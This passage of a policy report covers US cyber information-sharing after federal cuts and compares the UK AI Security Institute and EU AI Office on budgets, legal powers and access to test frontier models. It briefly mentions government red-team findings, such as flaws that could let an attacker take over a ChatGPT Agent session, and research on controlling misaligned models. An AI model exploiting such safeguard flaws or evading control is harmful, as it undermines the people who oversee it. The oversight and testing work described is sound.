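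CISA cut $10 million from the centre in March 2025, about half its budget, according to the National Association of Counties article *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). Federal money for some services continued until 30 September 2025, when CISA's agreement with CIS expired. CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* lists these services as network sensors, a tool that blocks malicious websites, and security advisories. CIS kept the centre open with about $1 million a month of its own money while it looked for paying members.

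The government said the centre duplicated other federal programmes, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. A shortage of money is less likely to explain the March cut, because Congress had not yet reduced CISA's budget.

### How many members stayed

The centre had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026 it had 5,618, including 21 states and two territories, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Just over half of the remaining members were local bodies whose states had paid for their membership, so the total could fall quickly if a few states stopped paying.

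States had different reasons for their decisions. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost what an official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided membership was not worth the price. Connecticut found the money but was not sure it could do so again.

The membership figures are only a rough guide to the cuts' effect, because joining used to be free and some former members may have made little use of the services. The June total probably leaves out organisations that are covered by a state deal but haven't signed up, since Texas alone bought cover for more than 6,000 organisations through November 2026. The number of states with such deals is also uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive counted 15 in June, but CIS's *Vermont Becomes the 13th State to Purchase MS-ISAC Membership* (2026) came out in late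 July. By November, NACo put the number at 16.

The centre's supply of data seems to have held up much better than its membership. In June it still collected data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Its chief executive, John Gilligan, said the quality of its threat information was as good as in the past. He has an interest in saying so because the centre sells memberships, but the figures make his claim plausible, since the members with the most equipment may have been the most likely to stay. The organisations that left lost much more than the centre did. They no longer get the full service, and some may find cyber insurance harder to afford because insurers consider whether a customer belongs to such a centre.

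CIS has tried to keep some contact with former members. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) describes a free programme that lets any of them attend events and see the data the centre produces. Organisations with annual budgets below $25 million can also apply for a free first year of membership. In June, 254 of the 1,592 members of that size had free or discounted membership.

### What CISA offered instead

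In *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*, CISA told state, local, tribal and territorial (SLTT) governments that it would support them directly with grants, free tools and expert advice. Some of the free tools may well replace what the centre provided. But CISA made the offer after losing a third of its staff. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the cuts and the changes to its partnership programmes left many state and local officials unsure how far they could rely on it.

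The grants were a poor substitute at first because recipients could not spend them on the centre's services. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which helps run the grants, relaxed that ban in mid-2026. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) explains that governments could then buy individual services from the centre, but not a membership that bundled several together, because the agency could not tell whether the price was reasonable. In October, a year after the centre's federal money ended, CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announced that the grants could pay for membership too.

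The future of the grants is also uncertain. States must spend at least 80 per cent of the money on services for local governments, which makes the programme useful to small towns. State and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reported that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress in November to renew the programme.

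A September report by the association of state chief information officers and GDIT, a contractor that sells technology services to governments, found that unreliable funding and scarce resources in small jurisdictions were major concerns (StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026)). The officials know their own budgets, but their concerns do not show whether attacks have become more successful.

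### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers information that companies voluntarily share with the government or one another. It limits lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the information from public records requests. It also protects companies from antitrust claims and restricts how regulators can use the information, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

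Congress wrote an expiry date into the government's cyber information-sharing law and has since let the law lapse twice. The dates below come mainly from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites CISA's guidance.

| Period | Status of the 2015 sharing law |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
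| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

Companies could still share information during the lapses, but with more legal risk. The second extension applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared information during a lapse therefore gained protection later, though they could not have counted on it at the time.

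Nobody has published figures on how much companies shared before, during and after the lapses. MeriTalk reported that Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said one company had gone from reporting attacks to CISA within 30 minutes to taking 24 hours. That delay could matter a great deal, since some attackers take over a network in minutes. But the example comes from one unnamed company, and Peters was campaigning to renew the law.

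Michael Daniel, the former Obama official, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data. In August 2025, *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) argued strongly for renewal and warned of "a considerable blow" to cybersecurity if Congress failed to act. In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much without a long-term extension. His assessment carries some weight because it goes against his earlier warning. However, the law was in force when he spoke, and security companies that share data every day may be less cautious than a hospital's lawyers.

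Better data might still not have shown whether the first lapse caused a fall in reports, because it coincided with the government shutdown of autumn 2025, which could have had the same effect.

The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants it to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, want a ten-year extension without other changes. The lapses were not an attempt to save money or shrink the government. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the law to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer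 without new legal protections*).

A temporary funding bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the law again. Paul will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

Renewing the law would still leave some doubt about how it applies to AI. Congress passed it before generative AI existed, and it does not mention AI-specific threats. Experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' account of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

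### Meeting in confidence

From 2006, companies and officials met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Each industry had a council of companies and a matching council of government agencies. CIPAC exempted their meetings from federal transparency rules, so a power company could describe a weakness without attackers learning about it from public minutes.

In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, announced that DHS would disband CIPAC (Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*). The department said little more than that CIPAC was not flexible enough. Nick Andersen of CISA later said, more specifically, that CIPAC's founding document had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and left no room for groups on subjects such as undersea cables (CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement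 critical infrastructure protection panel*). Those are fair criticisms, but DHS could have kept CIPAC running while it designed something better.

The gap lasted more than 15 months. Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is better evidence of a loss than the fall in the multi-state centre's membership, because the sectors' own representatives described the change and attributed it to the missing protections. Outsiders still cannot tell which warnings CISA missed.

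On 1 July 2026 DHS established the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows councils for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. CISA manages the councils and approves their members. The arrangement lasts two years, and DHS can renew it any number of times. Geller reported that CISA was still setting up ANCHOR-CI in September.

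The software trade group BSA welcomed ANCHOR-CI, but others doubted that it would restore candid discussion. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections companies had under CIPAC. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, said companies had relied on those protections to talk openly about weaknesses. The 2015 sharing law only partly replaces those protections, because it covers technical information about threats and defences but not necessarily wider conversations, such as how hospitals would cope with a long power cut.

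Fixler (2026), of the think tank FDD, warned that extra councils could mean duplicate meetings for companies with few staff to send. CISA may also have too few staff, because the 2027 budget request would remove most of the division that runs its partnerships just as the agency takes on more kinds of council. Congress has not approved that cut.

### A centre for AI threats

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised an information-sharing centre for AI threats, the AI-ISAC. DHS, the US AI centre and the White House cyber office were to set it up together. The Institute for Progress says that banks, utilities and similar companies would report attacks that used AI, and that the AI-ISAC would alert the others so that they could fix the same weakness.

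In February 2026 Andersen said a draft plan for the AI-ISAC was circulating among agencies, with no launch date. Andersen wanted to avoid creating a government body that competed with one run by industry. By early December there was still no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened. Limited funding may be part of the problem, since the Institute for Progress estimated that even a US AI centre with $26 million a year could do very little to help establish the AI-ISAC.

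In July, under EO 14409, the White House launched a group that overlaps with the AI-ISAC. AI developers and essential services use the group to share software flaws that AI has found. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Trump told the Treasury, the White House cyber office, the Defense Department and the NSA to set it up. The group could warn a bank about a flaw before anyone exploits it, whereas the AI-ISAC would also collect reports of attacks that had already happened.

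CISA is also missing from a newer White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The administration had proposed the AI-ISAC 16 months earlier to help solve this problem.

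### Who should pay

DHS argues that security is "most effectively owned and managed at the state and local levels", with federal support. States run their own networks and know which systems matter most to them. Charging for a service also shows who values it, and Kentucky decided it could do without the multi-state centre. Large companies can usually pay for their own defences, and some have begun to organise without the government. In May 2026 they formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

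The argument is much weaker for the smallest organisations. A town that struggles to pay for rubbish collection cannot hire a security team, however well it knows its own network. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties said even larger counties might struggle to afford the centre's fees, because they had more to pay for. Small companies have a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* warned that if the 2015 sharing law expired, companies would have to rely on themselves or on industry groups, leaving smaller organisations uninformed about threats.

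When a town reports an attack, much of the benefit goes to other towns, which can then block it, but the reporting town pays the whole fee. Towns that have to fund this protection themselves will therefore tend to buy less of it than the country needs. Chinese and Iranian government hackers also attack local systems, and defending against foreign governments is normally a federal job.

A state can solve much of the problem by buying membership for everyone, as Texas and Vermont did, but this doesn't help towns in states that refuse. Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to restore the centre's federal funding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*), but it had not become law by early December.

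A narrower subsidy, covering only small organisations, would cost less, and states and large counties could keep paying for their own membership. The centre's old budget of roughly $20 million was about $1,100 a year per member. At that rate, free membership for 10,000 small organisations would cost about $11 million a year, slightly more than CISA saved with its first cut.

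## Better-funded and legally empowered bodies: the UK and the EU

UK AISI receives about £66 million a year, six to nine times as much as the US AI centre, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, and the institute lost early access for several weeks. Since August 2026 the EU AI Office has had the power to demand access to models on the European market and to seek fines if a company refuses, but few of its staff can test them.

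### What Britain pays for

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. Britain has since changed its prime minister twice and its governing party once, and each new government has kept the institute.

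According to its website, UK AISI has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million to give to outside researchers. It also has priority access to Britain's research supercomputers, through a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Other scientists use the programme too, so that sum is not part of the institute's budget.

News reports give different ratios between the British and American budgets because they count the American one differently. The British budget of £66 million is about $89 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. Transformer took the US centre's budget as $15 million, which included half of a two-year loan, and put the British budget at "almost six times" that amount. ABC News counted only the $10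 million appropriation and put the US budget at about an eighth of the British one.

The ratio of £66 million to $10 million is closer to nine than eight. The lower number may come from a British figure of £60 million, which would give a ratio of eight. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would get £240 million from its department's 2025 settlement, or £60 million a year if spread over four years. Because the American loan period ended in September 2026, a ratio of eight or nine describes the present gap better than six.

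The gap will probably widen. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not give the number of years, but if the money were spread over three, it would raise the institute's budget to about £106 million a year. A British budget announcement is a better guide to future spending than an American budget request, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally get its spending approved.

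Pay at the institute is high for the British civil service. Its job advertisements have offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The top figure is about $195,000, almost the same as the top of the standard US federal pay scale in Washington. AI companies pay far more than either the institute or the US centre. The institute's main advantage over the centre is therefore that it can afford to hire more people.

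UK AISI has also changed leaders. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. A year later Henry de Zoete was director, and by October 2026 Geoffrey Irving had left the post of chief scientist. The institute still kept testing models and publishing results in 2026.

### A narrower name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

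Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee to explain where the dropped subjects would go. Other programmes in the department would deal with bias, and one of these was a funding competition for ways to reduce it. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from, and wrote that ministers could not ignore risks from "the models themselves".

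The institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covered dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. UK AISI's present research areas still include most of this, though bias is the clearest omission. They cover alignment (whether models behave as intended), control of models that don't, and AI's influence on people's views, as well as cyber misuse and safeguards.

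Funding for research on loss of control has grown since the institute changed its name. The UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that offers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the project would distribute up to £27 million. Not all of this is public money, because partners contribute some of it. Ministers would have had little reason to expand this work if they wanted the institute to study only crime and cyberattacks.

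The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier models, which have security weaknesses. The UK institute could become less willing to criticise such uses even if it kept studying the same risks.

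Kyle changed the institute's remit with a speech and a letter, without needing a vote in Parliament. UK AISI therefore depends on ministers much as the US centre depends on the Commerce Department. British ministers have so far used that control to give the institute more work and money.

### What a larger budget can find

A larger budget can change the result of a test. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing the testers use, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent trying to break into a network uses computing at every step, so testers who stop it after an hour to save money may record a failure where an attacker who paid for a day of computing would have succeeded. The institute wrote that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

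A body with a tenth of the money could still run good tests, but it would have to test fewer models or stop each test earlier. The institute has an interest in this finding because it needs money to run expensive tests, but the reasoning is sound.

UK AISI has also told the public more about American models than the US centre has. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos showing the model could exploit security weaknesses. The US centre has published no full assessment of an American model since late 2024.

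Developers publish system cards with new models to describe the models' abilities, risks and safety tests. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. It concluded that the British institute routinely finds flaws that other government agencies miss.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The cards cover only a few models from two companies, and the companies decide which findings to include and whom to credit. Because the US centre reports to developers in confidence, a developer may have fixed a flaw the centre found and not mentioned it.

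Budgets could also explain the difference. If UK AISI found five flaws and each body found flaws in proportion to its budget, the US centre would find fewer than one. A count of zero would then be unsurprising even if its testers were equally good. A simple count also gives a minor weakness in one filter the same weight as a method that defeats every safeguard.

Tests that find no serious flaw can be valuable too. According to Anthropic, the US centre judged Fable's safeguards to be strong. That finding may have helped officials in June, but a count of flaws would not include it.

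Earlier credits give a more balanced picture. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the US centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the same announcement, it credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI seems to produce more findings, but the US centre has found serious flaws when it has had access and time.

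### The American request to test first

The institute had trouble getting access to models from the start. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given it access before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted the government to name the companies that had refused.

Access had improved by 2026. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Four days earlier, however, the American export controls had led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for everyone.

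The next interruption affected the institute directly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations and does not give it to UK AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
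| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |

The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

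UK AISI's access to Mythos and Fable before release does not necessarily contradict the official, because US agencies may have tested those models first. But if the rule was old, Anthropic's treatment of the institute had changed. Kelly (2026) counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic did not submit a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Financial Times had already reported one of them, and Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised it with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

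The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government software, officials will want to fix them before more people can use the model. But UK AISI is part of a close ally's government and works with British intelligence, so the extra risk from its testers is probably small.

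If British testers had to wait for an American review of up to 30 days under EO 14409, they might have only a few days, or none, before the public release, and developers would have less time to fix any problems the testers found. If both governments tested at the same time, they could compare results while changes were still possible.

The White House restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither government has published terms that would prevent another interruption.

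The harm to UK AISI's work differed between the two models. Once Opus 5.5 was on general sale, the institute could test the public version like any other customer, so it mainly lost the chance to find problems before release. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, so the institute could not test it at all while the restriction lasted. Nobody has published a list of the tests it missed, or evidence that a dangerous flaw went unnoticed as a result.

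UK AISI kept its budget, staff and computing during these weeks, but it lost access because its agreements were voluntary and the companies had strong reasons to please their own government, which had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier. A larger budget would not have preserved that access, and the £120 million announced two weeks after the reversal will not prevent another loss.

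### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

British ministers have resisted turning the institute into a regulator. When asked about giving it binding powers, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). For example, a medical regulator would judge an AI tool that reads scans.

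In the Commons, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that the voluntary approach was failing and asked the government to review it. She pointed out that UK AISI's tests before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Grok is a weak example, because Britain already has laws and a regulator for illegal images online. But Dodds was right that the institute can only advise. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model in which it has found a dangerous flaw.

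A British law requiring access to models would help only partly. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, which would give a company that wanted those customers a legal reason to resist an American request. But the company could instead delay its British launch, which might harm it less than a dispute with Washington. The law also would not cover a model offered only to American organisations.

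A voluntary system has advantages too. Companies might give a regulator only what the law requires, but they may share more with testers who cannot fine them, including early versions of a model and details of how they built its safeguards. UK AISI's website describes this kind of "privileged access" to companies' methods.

In October the government planned to amend a cybersecurity bill so that operators of critical infrastructure would face stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches, according to Butcher. Burnham also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards. Neither plan would give UK AISI a legal right to test a model.

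### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office exercises most of these powers. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. For models on the European market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

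The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
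|---|---|
| Information | Require documents about the model and the developer's tests |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

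A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion just for refusing to give the Commission access for an evaluation. UK AISI and the US centre have no comparable powers.

The duty to report incidents falls on the developer. This fills a gap in the planned US reporting rule, which would place the duty on the company that the developer's AI agent attacked. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

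These powers are weaker before a model goes on sale. The Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a model enters the European market, so the AI Office has no clear right to test models in advance, which UK AISI does by agreement. It is also unclear whether the Act would cover an accident during a developer's own tests, like the one at Hugging Face. A model offered only to US organisations, like Mythos 5.1, would probably also be outside the office's powers.

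The EU would be in a stronger position than Britain once a model was on sale in Europe. If the White House then asked a developer to refuse European testers, the developer might still comply, but it would risk a fine and the loss of European customers, a risk it did not face in Britain.

### Staff and early work in Brussels

The Commission said in 2024 that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people, and in 2025 it had a little over 125. This is about the size of UK AISI's technical staff alone, but most of the office's employees do other work. The office began with five units, one for AI safety and the others for regulation, research, innovation and projects for the public good. Its staff also includes lawyers, economists and administrators.

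The office hired many of its technology specialists as contract staff on the EU's fixed pay scales, which make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. To add expertise, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. Contractors can run the tests, but the office still needs people who can choose which tests to run and spot mistakes in the results. It also has to defend its conclusions if a company challenges them in court.

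Before August 2026 the office mainly produced rules and guidance. It issued guidelines on which companies the duties cover, a template for summarising training data, and the code of practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties bind all of them, but companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

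It is too early to judge the office by its fines. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and a chance to respond, which could easily take longer than the four months between August and December. Requests for information and changes to a company's safeguards would be earlier signs that the powers are having an effect, though the Commission may keep both confidential.

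In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, until as late as 2028. It did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The proposal would also have made the AI Office responsible for supervising more kinds of AI system, including some in very large online platforms. That would give the office more authority and more work, so without enough new staff it could have less time to test frontier models.

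### The renamed international network

The American, British and European bodies also work together in a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and the other members include Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American bodies did in 2025, but the new name describes its technical work fairly well.

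The network has no power over developers and cannot get a model for a member that lacks access. Its members develop shared methods and try them in joint tests. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, they tested AI agents in several languages, which matters because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. In early 2026 the network published key practices and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI systems, according to NIST. UK AISI and the US centre also still work together directly, for example to assess Kimi K3.

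Other governments have shown more interest since UK AISI evaluated Mythos. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Britain planned to use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models.

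Shared methods are most useful to countries that cannot afford a large institute. A small team in Kenya could use a test that Britain had developed, or rely on a British result without repeating the work. But the team would still depend on someone else having access to the newest American models. Even Britain temporarily lost that access in September 2026.
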